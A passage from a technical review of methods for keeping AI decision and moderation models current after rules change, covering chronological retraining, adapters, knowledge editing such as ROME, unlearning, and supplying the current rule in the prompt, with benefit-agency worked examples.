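Date order alone improved three scores and lowered three, including both scores for the human rights court. Several of these differences are smaller than their reported standard deviations. When the researchers repeated the test over many successive periods, date order alone beat shuffling only on the two British tasks. They attribute the losses to the models overfitting to recent documents and forgetting older ones. In the repeated test, date order with replay beat shuffling on all six tasks, by 0.2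 to 4.0 points.

Other methods limit forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier periods. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It gave the most consistent results over successive periods.

The study tested models only on later documents, so it infers forgetting from weaker results on new data. It doesn't measure how many old cases a model would get wrong after sequential training, which an agency with claims pending under the old rule would need to know. Four of the tasks also provide little evidence about changed outcomes, because a fisheries act is still about fisheries after Parliament amends it.

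Replay can reinforce the old rule after a rule change. Every replayed refusal of an applicant with an income of $1,600 teaches the model the old limit again, so engineers have to remove or relabel the affected cases in the replay store too.

### A separate component for each period

Another way to avoid overwriting old knowledge is to give each period its own weights. *LexTempus* (Santosh and Vuong, 2025) freezes the weights of GPT-2, a small language model, and adds an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, which is trained on judgments in date order. During training, the system tracks perplexity, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next word. If perplexity departs sharply from its recent level, the system freezes the existing adapters and adds a new one that starts as a copy of the previous one.

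For each new text, a component called a router decides how much to use each adapter. It measures the distance d_i from the text to the nearest cluster of texts that trained adapter i, and gives that adapter the weight

w_i = (1/d_i) / Σ_j (1/d_j)

If two adapters are at distances of 2 and 4, their weights are two thirds and one third. The router then averages the adapters in these proportions instead of choosing one.

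On human rights judgments, LexTempus reached a perplexity of 2.46, compared with 3.22 for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. A single adapter reached 2.53, which is about nine tenths of the improvement. LexTempus trained less than 1% as many weights as full fine-tuning, and it took 12% longer to make predictions than a model with replay.

A rule change can go undetected in this system because both the trigger and the router depend on wording. Raising an income limit barely alters how officials write decisions, so perplexity may not change. Even if engineers add a new adapter by hand, the router may give the old adapter most of the weight, because newly eligible applications still resemble old refusals.

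Choosing models by date solves part of this problem. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains separate language models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. For each question, it excludes every model whose slice ends after the question's date. This helps prevent the system from applying later rules to earlier cases. But a question about current law still draws on all the older models, so the system may apply outdated rules.

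Chronological training and LexTempus both need examples from the new period, so they still require waiting for new decisions. Prior and colleagues call both methods "reactive" for this reason. Relabelled or synthetic cases could supply the missing examples. Engineers could train a new adapter on these cases, keep the old adapter for claims under the old rule, and use the date to choose which adapter handles a claim. None of these studies tested that combination. Any flaws in the relabelled or synthetic cases would affect the new adapter, and each further rule change would add another adapter to maintain.

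### Training text of mixed dates

Developers often train a language model further on a large body of text to improve its knowledge of a language or field. This can teach the model old rules as well as new ones. Each training step makes the model more likely to produce the words in the document it is training on, so a newspaper article from 2012 reinforces that year's benefit rate just as a recent article reinforces the current one. If the old rate appears more often and the text gives no dates, further training may make the model more likely to give the old rate.

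The European Court of Human Rights long accepted that states could refuse legal recognition to transgender people, as it did in *Cossey v. United Kingdom* (1990), but abandoned that position in *Christine Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (2002). When Santosh and Vuong had models write the reasoning for a later case, *L. v. Lithuania*, the model trained with replay relied on *Cossey*, while LexTempus cited *Goodwin*.

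This is one of only two chosen examples, and the training data may have included the judgment in *L. v. Lithuania* itself. The replay model also did slightly better than LexTempus on perplexity and wrote text that agreed more closely with real judgments, so average scores can fail to show when a model has returned to overruled law.

In *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model*, Nicolaysen (2026) looked for the same effect in a publicly released model. He compared Google's Gemma 4 with Borealis 2, which the National Library of Norway made by training Gemma 4 further. Before questioning either model, he registered his analysis and his hypothesis that Borealis 2 would give outdated values more often than Gemma 4.

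The questions came from a benchmark in *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026), built from 916 numeric values in Norwegian law, such as amounts, percentages and age limits. Each question gives a date, and a program checks the answer against the history of the provision to distinguish outdated values from numbers that were never correct. The comparison used 503 questions where the correct value had replaced a different one by 1 January 2025, so that both models could have learned it.

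Both models gave a usable answer to 411 of these questions. Only Borealis 2 gave an outdated value on 10 of them, and only Gemma 4 did on 11. Borealis 2's rate of outdated answers was therefore 0.2 percentage points lower (95% interval for the difference: −2.7 to +2.5). Nicolaysen had decided in advance that a difference of less than ten points would be too small to matter, so this one counts as negligible.

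This result is limited because the models had learned few legal values, so they had few old ones to repeat. Borealis 2 answered only 14 of the 503 questions correctly and Gemma 4 only 23, and over 80% of each model's answers were wrong numbers other than the outdated values. In an earlier run on a larger set of questions, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right value 46.7% of the time and an outdated one 6.5% of the time. Further training might have a different effect on a model that has learned this many values.

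The two models differed in how often they gave values that had not yet taken effect on the date in the question. On 31 questions only Gemma 4 made this error, and on four only Borealis 2 did. Nicolaysen does not identify a cause for the difference.

Even a large difference in outdated answers would not have shown that old text caused it. The National Library trained Gemma 4 on more text and also fine-tuned it, and newspaper articles were only part of what changed. Each model also comes from a single training run. To isolate the effect of old text, researchers would have to train several copies of the same model on the same collection, removing the superseded passages for half of them.

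## Can an old rule be edited out of a model's weights?

Retraining changes a model by showing it many examples. In knowledge editing, an engineer instead calculates a change to selected weights so that the model gives a new answer on one matter and keeps its other answers. An edit needs little more than a statement of what changed, so an institution could make one without new decisions or a large training set. Researchers developed most editing methods for language models and for simple facts, such as which city a building is in.

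### How ROME rewrites a fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) is a good example to work through because its main step is a single formula. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle and the object is Seattle.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" looked for where a model retrieves facts. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, the start of a factual sentence and recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer computes. They then added random noise to the subject's name, which usually made the model lose the answer. Finally, they kept the noise but restored the original activations at one layer and one word. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer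 by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15 at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward modules, in which a pair of matrices processes each word separately.

ROME treats the second of these matrices, W, as a store of key–value pairs. A key k is a list of numbers that represents the subject. Multiplying the matrix by the key gives a value, Wk, which carries what the model has learned about that subject. To change a fact, ROME computes a key k\* by averaging activations over short texts that end in the subject's name. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the new object likely without changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. Finally, it replaces W with

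W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys already in use, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text. Of all the changes that make W_new times k\* exactly equal to v\*, the formula gives the one that disturbs the other stored values least, measured by squared error. The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row.

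The other values can still change a little. If C is the identity matrix and every key has length one, the value for a key at right angles to k\* stays the same, while the value for a key whose dot product with k\* is 0.2 changes by a fifth of the edit. If a model represents two benefits by similar keys, an edit to one will partly change the other.

Researchers judge an edit mainly by three properties. Reliability means that the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generality means it also does so when the question is reworded. Locality means its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. When Meng and colleagues inserted false facts into GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that should have stayed the same, the correct answer was more probable than the inserted one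 in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. These scores are lenient because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one.

Meng and colleagues also note that ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so teaching a model where the Space Needle is doesn't teach it which landmark that city has. They did not study logical or numerical knowledge, and an income limit involves both.

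### Why a rule is harder to edit than a fact

In the benefit program whose income limit rises from $1,500 to $1,800, the edit would have the benefit as its subject and $1,800 as its object. If the edit works, the model answers "$1,800" when someone asks for the limit. But the model must also approve an applicant with an income of $1,600, which requires it to compare that income with the limit as well as recall the limit.

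Suppose that anyone who receives this benefit automatically qualifies for a housing benefit. The applicant now qualifies for both, even though the housing rules have not changed and contain no income figure. Suppose also that people have 30 days to appeal a refusal. That deadline must stay the same, but it no longer matters to this applicant, who has no refusal to appeal. A sample letter in the training text tells someone with her income that she is over the $1,500 limit. If the model drafts letters from that sample, it has to change the figure, the conclusion and the paragraph about appeals.

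*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such consequences the ripple effect of an edit, meaning all the other facts that the model must add, change or delete. For example, moving Rome from Italy to France would also change the Colosseum's country. *ChainEdit* (2025) derives some of these linked facts from logical rules and edits them in the same batch. That could work for the housing benefit if someone writes down the link, but it can't cover every applicant, because a rule applies to any number of possible cases.

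When an edit does change other facts, the changes may not follow the law's logic. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that an edit tends to spread to facts that the model stores in similar weights, even if they are logically unrelated. Raising one benefit's limit might therefore change the limit of a similarly worded benefit and leave the housing benefit unchanged.

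Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, measured a gap of up to 24% between scores on edited facts and scores on their expected consequences. The size of the gap is uncertain because the models were versions of GPT-2, and with the editing method ROME they scored below 17 out of 100 even on the edited facts. Some of the expected consequences also don't strictly follow, such as a husband sharing his wife's new citizenship.

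Exceptions are a further problem because they depend on words such as "not" and "unless". In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's native language is English. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They did the same when the edit stated that her language is *not* English. All nine editing methods failed the negation test on all four datasets. The researchers suspect that an edit ties the subject's name to the new answer and largely bypasses the words between them. If so, an edit stating that the limit does not apply to carers could strengthen the link between carers and the limit.

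In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested rule editing directly. They altered 200 rules from mathematics and physics and wrote each one as a formula, a description and a worked example. One altered rule defines the geometric mean of a and b as √(a + b), so that 16 and 9 give 5. The model seemed to use early layers for formulas and descriptions and middle layers for worked examples, so their method, DMLE, edits both groups of layers. The table gives percentages for Qwen2-7B, a small open model.

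| Method | Reliability | Consistent across the three forms | Correct on numerical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.3 | 19.6 | 38.9 |
| MEMIT, a version of ROME for many facts | 97.8 | 19.6 | 39.9 |
| New rule in the prompt | 93.2 | 29.1 | 50.6 |
| All three forms, written into the same layers | 97.2 | 82.5 | 50.6 |
| DMLE | 98.2 | 87.6 | 64.6 |

After editing with ROME or MEMIT, the model repeated the new rule almost every time but rarely used it consistently. Most of DMLE's gain in consistency seems to come from writing the rule in all three forms, since consistency in the fourth row is already 82.5% without separate layers. The researchers had applied ROME and MEMIT to one form at a time. Choosing the layers helped more with numerical examples, although DMLE still got about a third of them wrong. On LLaMA-3-8B, DMLE's consistency was only 45.9%.

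An engineer who edits a legal rule should therefore include worked cases as well as the rule's text. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues left out rules that were long or "heavily conditional", as most eligibility rules are.

### A test with fictional amendments

*LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared editing with other ways of updating a model's knowledge of law. Law students hired for the study rewrote 180 articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code. The amendments were fictional, so no model could have learned them in training. Some changed the penalty or another legal consequence, and others changed the conduct or conditions that an article covers.

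The benchmark's four main tasks require the model to recite the new article, name the article when given its text, judge whether a particular detail has changed, and answer a multiple-choice question about a legal scenario. The amendment changes the right answer to every scenario question. Further questions about 60 unchanged articles measure locality.

The researchers tested three editing methods on four Chinese language models with 6 to 13 billion weights. Besides ROME, they used Knowledge Neurons, which changes individual neurons linked to a fact, and Self-Edit, which has the model write questions and answers about the new article and then trains the model on them. They compared these methods with full fine-tuning, LoRA fine-tuning and retrieval. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models.

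| Method | Recites the article | Names the article | Spots changed details | Answers the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.6 | 27.5 | 57.1 | 37.1 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 0.6 | 27.2 | 57.2 | 36.9 |
| ROME | 1.1 | 1.4 | 15.9 | 9.7 |
| Self-Edit | 73.2 | 13.5 | 51.9 | 38.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 66.0 | 25.1 | 61.1 | 31.1 |
| LoRA | 0.7 | 26.8 | 56.8 | 36.4 |
| Retrieval by matching words | 11.8 | 81.9 | 58.3 | 35.8 |
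| Correct article in the prompt | 39.2 | 90.3 | 63.9 | 50.7 |

The scenario column tests the task closest to a decision model's work, and no method that changed the weights improved it by more than 1.5 points on average. Self-Edit and full fine-tuning taught most of the models to recite the new law without teaching them to apply it. Fine-tuning's average is low because one model scored zero afterwards; the other three gained about a point. The models also learned in only one direction, as Meng and colleagues had warned. After full fine-tuning, one model could recite 93% of the new articles but could name only 7% of them from their text.

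Without an update, the models averaged 37% on the scenarios, which is surprisingly high because every right answer had changed and a model that applied the old law perfectly would have scored zero. The models evidently did not know the old articles well, so the benchmark is weak evidence about how hard it is to override a rule that a model does know well.

The test was also harder than the task ROME was designed for, which was inserting one short object, such as the name of a city. Here ROME had to insert 180 articles averaging 124 Chinese characters. Separate copies of the Baichuan2 model that each received the amendments to one chapter averaged 35.6% on the scenarios, while a single copy that received all the amendments scored zero.

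Knowledge Neurons and LoRA did best on locality among the methods that change weights. This means little, because they hardly changed any of the models' answers. Editing did not save time either. Updating Baichuan2 with ROME took 3,400 seconds on four processors, while full fine-tuning took 1,809 seconds on two.

*AUTOLAW* (Nguyen, Pham and Sun, 2025), a later test on Singapore's regulations, had a similar result. It tried ten editing methods on Llama 3.1, using 3,150 invented scenarios that each contained a subtle violation, such as a discreet bite of a sandwich on a train. One method, WISE, scored well on reliability and generality, apparently because it made the model answer "Yes" to everything, which was the right answer for every scenario. Only the locality test exposed the problem. Most of the other methods damaged the model's general abilities. Preference training, which teaches a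 model to favour better answers over worse ones, raised Llama's F1 score by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why reported success rates were too high

Papers on model editing had often reported success rates near 100%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on ordinary questions that a model had previously answered wrongly. The edited Llama 2 model got 38.5% of them right on average, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

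Much of the difference came from teacher forcing. In this shortcut, the tester supplies the correct answer so far, which a real user couldn't do, and asks the model only for the next word. Suppose the right answer is "eighteen hundred dollars". If the model's first word is "fifteen", the tester still supplies "eighteen" before asking for the second word. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that each later word then doesn't depend on the words the model produced.

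The usual tests also cut off the model's output at the length of the right answer, which hides any errors that come afterwards. One model was edited to learn that April Fools' Day ends at noon on April 1st, but it wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". In one comparison on Llama 3, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model could finish its answer. The lower figure is the relevant one here because an applicant would read the whole letter.

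Performance was much worse after many edits. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the average score was 9.3%, and ROME and MEMIT scored at most 0.2%. A smaller experiment with MEMIT suggests why. The first 20 edits initially worked well but lost much of their effect as later batches changed the weights again, and the later edits were less effective to begin with.

### Have newer methods solved this?

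Newer methods handle long sequences of edits much better. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that the most durable of these methods share a step that rescales each update using running statistics from all earlier edits. This keeps the updates small and makes them point in nearly unrelated directions, so they interfere less. Their method, StableEdit, also makes practice edits first to get reliable statistics.

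After about 17,000 edits to Llama 3, StableEdit scored 81.2% on the edited facts. AlphaEdit, an earlier method designed to protect existing knowledge, scored 63.2%, and MEMIT scored almost zero. After 500,000 edits, StableEdit still scored 72.4%. These figures can't be compared with the 38.5% above because the two studies used different questions and the unedited Llama 3 already scored 24.9% on this test.

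*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports a similar pattern over 10,000 edits. ROME and MEMIT increasingly damaged the model's general abilities, and AlphaEdit did well at first but later declined, while the paper's own method preserved them better. The type of edit also matters. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) studies edits to related facts about the same subject, which resemble an amending act that changes a benefit's income limit, age limit and deadline together. Its method led the alternatives on Llama 3.1 up to 20 successive edits, with an overall score of 67.3%, but fell to 59.2% at 40.

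The 2024 verdict was therefore wrong on one point, because successive edits need not ruin a model. The results are less encouraging on whether a model can work out the consequences of an edit. On Mistral, StableEdit raised the score on edited facts from 39% to 79%, but it scored only 37% on questions that require several steps of reasoning. A version without the rescaling step, whose edits had almost no effect, scored 30% on those questions. An agency that amends a few dozen provisions a year has no use for 500,000 edits, but it does need the model to apply a new income limit when it works out housing benefit.

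An institution that uses a commercial model through its provider's servers usually has no access to the weights, so it can't edit them. ROME and similar methods don't transfer directly to a classifier trained on case files, because its input contains no named subject that stands for the rule and could serve as the key.

### Removing the old rule

Editing replaces an answer, whereas unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model. Engineers typically train the model to make the unwanted answer less likely, and also train it on other material to preserve its general abilities. Unlearning suits a private address or a stolen text, which the model should never reproduce. It is less suited to a superseded rule, because the institution still has legitimate uses for the rule.

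If the new income limit applies only to claims made after it took effect, a model that has lost the old limit will make premature errors on every older claim from someone whose income falls between the two limits. It also can't explain to a claimant why the agency refused her last year, or check that refusal on appeal. A model needs both the old and new versions of a statute to choose between them, and Wang, Su and colleagues point out that this choice depends on the case, including its timing and the severity of the penalties.

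Removing only the part of a rule that changed is also hard. The old and new benefit rules differ in one number and share everything else, including the definition of income, the exceptions and the appeal procedure. Training a model to forget documents that state the old rule could weaken those shared parts too. Training it to avoid the figure $1,500 could cause errors in another program where $1,500 is still the correct limit. Even a perfect removal wouldn't teach the model that the limit is now $1,800.

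Suppressed knowledge can also come back. Liu and colleagues cite 2025 research by Xie and others in which edited models tended to revert to their original knowledge when given carefully crafted prompts. That research concerns editing, but unlearning faces a similar difficulty if the model has learned the old rule in several ways. Training it not to answer "$1,500" to a direct question may leave intact what it learned from thousands of refused applications. The model could still refuse someone with an income of $1,600, and further training on old documents could teach it the old figure again.

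An engineer can undo a ROME edit and recover the original model exactly by subtracting the matrix that ROME added to its weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the matrix's rank-one form can also help identify the edited layer. Reversibility is a weakness if the aim is to erase a secret, but an agency could use it to keep the unedited model for older claims and the edited one for new claims. The agency would still need a reliable way to send each claim to the right model, and the edited model would still have to apply the new rule correctly.

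## Does it work to give the model the current rule with each case?

An institution can put the current rule in a language model's prompt with each case, without changing the model's weights. In Wang and colleagues' test with fictional amendments, this worked better than every method that changed the weights, but the models still got almost half of the legal scenarios wrong even with the right rule in the prompt.

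### From months to hours

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a conventional moderation classifier never receives the policy it enforces, so when the policy changes, people have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain the classifier. A language model that receives the policy with each post can apply a policy change starting with the next post.

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) claims that this approach cuts the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. Experts write the policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning and look for ambiguities in the policy to clarify. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the policy.

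The procedure removes most of the human labelling and the wait for moderators to learn the new policy. Experts still have to write the policy, label the test examples and settle disagreements, and OpenAI recommends that people keep checking the results and concentrate on difficult cases. The claim is also only about speed, so a platform could finish the cycle in an afternoon and still have a model that makes many mistakes.

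A platform that can't afford to run a large model on every post loses part of this advantage. OpenAI suggests using GPT-4's labels to fine-tune a much smaller model, but this fixes the policy in the smaller model's weights. Each time the policy changes, the large model has to relabel examples and engineers have to retrain the small one, although they don't have to wait for human labels.

A benefit agency's staff also can't reword a statute when a model misreads it, as a platform's experts can with a policy. The staff would have to add guidance to the prompt instead, and that guidance could itself get the law wrong.

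### Training a model to follow any policy

General-purpose language models have learned conventional ideas of what counts as hate speech or harassment, and can often label a post correctly without using the policy. The training of *CoPE*, a moderation model with 9 billion parameters, is designed to make this shortcut fail. Each training example consists of a policy, a post and a label, and the same post appears with different policies that give it opposite labels.

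Suppose a post mocks a religious group without threatening anyone. A policy against all demeaning remarks about religious groups would ban the post, while a policy against only threats of violence would allow it. If three of five policies ban the post and two allow it, a model that ignores the policy can be right at most 60% of the time.

For each subject, such as hate speech or drug sales, the developers wrote a moderate policy and four versions ranging from very lenient to very strict. For some subjects, they then made three to five variants of each version through small edits, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. These variants resemble the many legal amendments that change only a few words.

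The developers tested the model on posts and policy variants kept out of training. The table gives F1 scores, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison.

| Content | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 |
| Hate speech, public dataset | 84 | 84 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 |

On harassment, everything GPT-4o flagged was a violation, but it found only 17% of the violations. It may have applied a narrower definition of harassment than the one in the policies, though the scores alone don't prove this. CoPE's results are good evidence that a small model can learn to follow a revised policy on a familiar subject, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar subjects, because the test policies covered the same subjects as the training policies and the same team wrote both in the same format.

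OpenAI used a different method for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. In training, the model received a policy and some content, reasoned about them and chose a label. OpenAI rewarded it when its judgment matched an expert's. OpenAI later released an openly available version of this approach, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model classified the content correctly under every policy. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, while the models they were built from scored 32.5% and 32.1%. GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

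The strict scoring accounts for much of this. If the test used five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right about 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right 46% of the time. With ten policies, the same score would require about 93% on each. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so the accuracy per policy is unknown. The 46% is still the relevant figure for an agency applying several rules to one claim, because a single mistake can make the whole decision wrong.

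OpenAI also tested the models on a 2022 moderation dataset using its internal policies, one of which it adapted to account for changes since then. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 score of 82.9, against 79.8 for GPT-5. A policy in the prompt can also be swapped for an earlier one, which is useful to an agency that still has claims pending under an old rule, because a classifier trained only on new labels can't apply that rule.

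### Rules that were not in the training data

CoPE's test policies were variants of ones it had trained on. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, tested whether a model can use a rule left out of its training. They extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources, including the European Union's AI Act, and had language models write requests that broke or complied with each rule. They trained BabelGuard-7B, which receives a rule with the text to judge. They withheld a random 10% of the rules from the first stage of training and added them in a second stage, along with about five examples for each older rule.

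After the second stage, the model did equally well on old and newly introduced rules. Its F1 score was 0.97 for both on simple requests and 0.90 for both on requests that disguised a violation as routine business. Learning the new rules therefore didn't noticeably worsen its performance on the old ones. But by then the model had trained on both sets of rules, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of supplying a new rule without training on it.

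For that, the researchers went back to the model as it was after the first stage. The table gives F1 scores for the withheld rules. The last row gives scores after the second stage, and the last column covers replies written by a language model, which were the hardest to judge.

| Condition | Simple requests | Disguised requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule not supplied and not in training | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
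| Rule supplied but not in training | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Rule supplied and in training | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Giving the model the rule in the prompt raised the average from 0.61 to 0.75, and also training on the rule raised it to 0.85. The prompt alone therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement. An institution could add a new rule to the prompt the day it takes effect and still gain from training on examples later.

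These results probably overstate how well the method handles amendments. The researchers chose the withheld rules at random and did not design them to contradict anything the model had learned. General ideas about safety were often enough to give the right answer, which is why the model reached 0.61 without the rule. An amendment that reverses an outcome is harder, because what the model has learned leads to the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues describe adapting to an entirely new regulatory system as an open problem.

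### When memory overrides the supplied text

A language model's output depends on both its prompt and its training. These can conflict when a well-known statute is amended, because the prompt contains the new text while the training data contain many copies of the old one. The model may then answer according to the old text.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *BLT*, tested for this error with sections of the United States Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. They altered one subsection, put the whole section in the prompt and asked for the exact text of that subsection. If the subsection contained a number, they usually raised or lowered the last number by 1. Otherwise they made another small change that mattered legally, such as replacing "and" with "or" or "shall" with "may". Because the amendments were invented, a model that returned the original wording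 was almost certainly reproducing it from its training data.

In 1,000 short prompts, GPT-4-turbo returned the unamended text 44 times, Claude 2.1 17 times, GPT-4o ten times and Google's chat-bison four times. If a model made this error at GPT-4-turbo's rate in the benefit example, it would wrongly refuse about 26 of the 600 people affected each year. At GPT-4o's rate, it would wrongly refuse six. A model that knew only the old limit would refuse all 600, so supplying the current text would prevent most of the errors caused by the rule change. The rest would be hard to notice, because an auditor who checked the prompt would find the correct law in it.

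However, copying a rule is easier than applying it. A model might quote the new limit of $1,800 correctly and still refuse an applicant with an income of $1,600, much as models with edited weights could recite a new rule without using it consistently. The error rate in decisions could therefore be higher than in this test. But the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may rely less on memory when the prompt contradicts it.

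Memory also caused only a minority of the errors. In a smaller test with 100 short prompts, GPT-4-turbo got 23 amended subsections wrong but returned the old wording for only seven of them. For many of the others, it returned text from the wrong subsection. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo on similar exercises raised its accuracy on amended subsections from 56% to 100%, but even before fine-tuning, that model never returned the old wording in this test. It had learned to find the right passage, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning stops a model from relying on memory.

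More recent models still lose points when the law changes. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 14 tasks based on Chinese environmental enforcement cases. The five leading models scored between 69.9 and 77.6 out of 100 on the task about legal change. GPT-5.5 scored 76.9, slightly less than the medium-sized open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers consider this a task that models handle fairly reliably, but all five scored 11 to 20 points higher on identifying the type of penalty. Memory of the old law may explain only part of that gap, because the two tasks differ in other ways and the scores don't show whether wrong answers followed the old law.

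Thinking mode did not improve GPT-5.5's overall score, which was 65.9 with it and 66.3 without it. The five leading models did far worse at finding contradictions in the evidence, where none scored above 29.1. An agency that gives a model the current rule therefore still needs someone to establish the facts of each case.

The prompt also has to contain every rule that affects the decision. If it includes the new income limit but not the linked rule on housing benefit, the model's output will depend on the version of the housing rule in its training data, which may be out of date.

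### Vague rules and small changes of wording

*CoPE* was trained only on policies that different people would apply in nearly the same way. A ban on "offensive content about protected groups" would not qualify, because a model could apply it using general associations with offensiveness. A ban on calls for violence that defines violence and lists the protected groups forces the model to use the policy's wording. The training policies also left out criteria that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended.

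Courts and agencies routinely have to decide questions of truth and intention, so CoPE's scores don't carry over to, for instance, a rule about fraud. Vague standards are difficult for a similar reason. If "reasonable" efforts to find work become "all reasonable" efforts, the prompt will include the new word, but the model still has to work out what that word requires. It will probably draw on decisions and commentary about the old standard. The vaguer the new text is, the more the model has to rely on older material that the amendment may have made obsolete.

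Clear rules can also cause trouble if the model reacts to differences in wording that have no legal effect. *CoPE* cites Palla and colleagues' warning that minor variations in phrasing make a prompted model's output inconsistent. OpenAI, however, presents sensitivity to small differences in wording as an advantage, because it lets a model respond to a revision at once.

This is a particular risk during an update, because one edit can change the prompt for every case. Suppose the benefit agency rewrites all its guidance in plainer language when it raises the income limit. The model might then decide some claims differently because the savings rule is worded differently, even though its meaning is the same. If this happened to 1% of the 9,400 unaffected applicants, 94 people would receive a different decision for no legal reason. The agency could reduce the risk by editing only the words that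 the amendment changed.

### Long rulebooks

A complete body of law is usually too long to include with every case. Pang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Legal-R1*, built a database of 296 Chinese laws containing 43,117 articles. Their system retrieves selected articles for each question and stores each article's effective date.

Long prompts sharply reduced accuracy in Blair-Stanek and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o's accuracy on amended subsections fell from 94% with the shortest prompts, of up to 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 English words), to 28% with the longest, of up to 128,000 tokens. Its accuracy on unamended subsections fell almost as far, from 91% to 30%, and it returned the old wording only once in 100 of the longest prompts, so the difficulty was mostly in finding the right passage. Current models may do much better, but an institution should test its own model with prompts as long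 as those it will use in practice.

Giving the model a handful of rules seems to cause less trouble. When Zhao and colleagues gave BabelGuard-7B three to six candidate rules instead of one, its F1 score fell by only 0.01 on simple and disguised requests, and by 0.06 on replies. Retrieving a few provisions keeps the prompt short, but if the search misses the amended article, the model again answers from memory.

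### Choosing between a prompted rule and a trained classifier

Whether it is practical to prompt a model with the rule often depends on the number of cases. Zhao and colleagues timed several models on the same kind of processor. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes out its reasoning, took an average of 13.3 seconds per item. BabelGuard-7B took 1.5 seconds, and DuoGuard, a small safety classifier, took 0.02 seconds. One processor running gpt-oss-safeguard could handle the benefit agency's 10,000 yearly applications in about 37 hours. A platform with ten million posts a day would need more than 1,500 processors for gpt-oss-safeguard but only three for DuoGuard. Better software could lower these numbers, but the gap between the models would remain large.

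OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. To limit this use, the company has small, fast classifiers select the content that the slower model reviews. But if a platform trained its small classifier under the old policy, posts that only the new policy bans may never reach the model that has the new text.

CoPE is much faster than gpt-oss-safeguard because it outputs only a 0 or a 1, but it gives no reasons, and a benefit agency usually has to explain a refusal. The reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard writes could help, but OpenAI warns that it can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt, so an official would still have to check the explanation against the rule.

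A trained classifier may also be more accurate while the rule stays the same. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. But after a rule change, the training labels for the affected cases are wrong. In the first section's example, the classifier's error rate rose from 5% to 10.4% when the income limit changed. A prompted model that got 8% of all cases wrong would have been the worse choice before the change, but afterwards it would make 800 errors per 10,000 applicants instead of 1,040. It would wrongly refuse 48 of the 600 newly eligible people, while the old classifier would refuse 570.

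The classifier regains its lead once engineers have retrained it on correctly relabelled cases and its error rate has returned to 5%. Its advantage therefore depends on how long retraining takes compared with the time between rule changes. If a platform revises a policy every month and needs two months to relabel and retrain, its classifier is never up to date.

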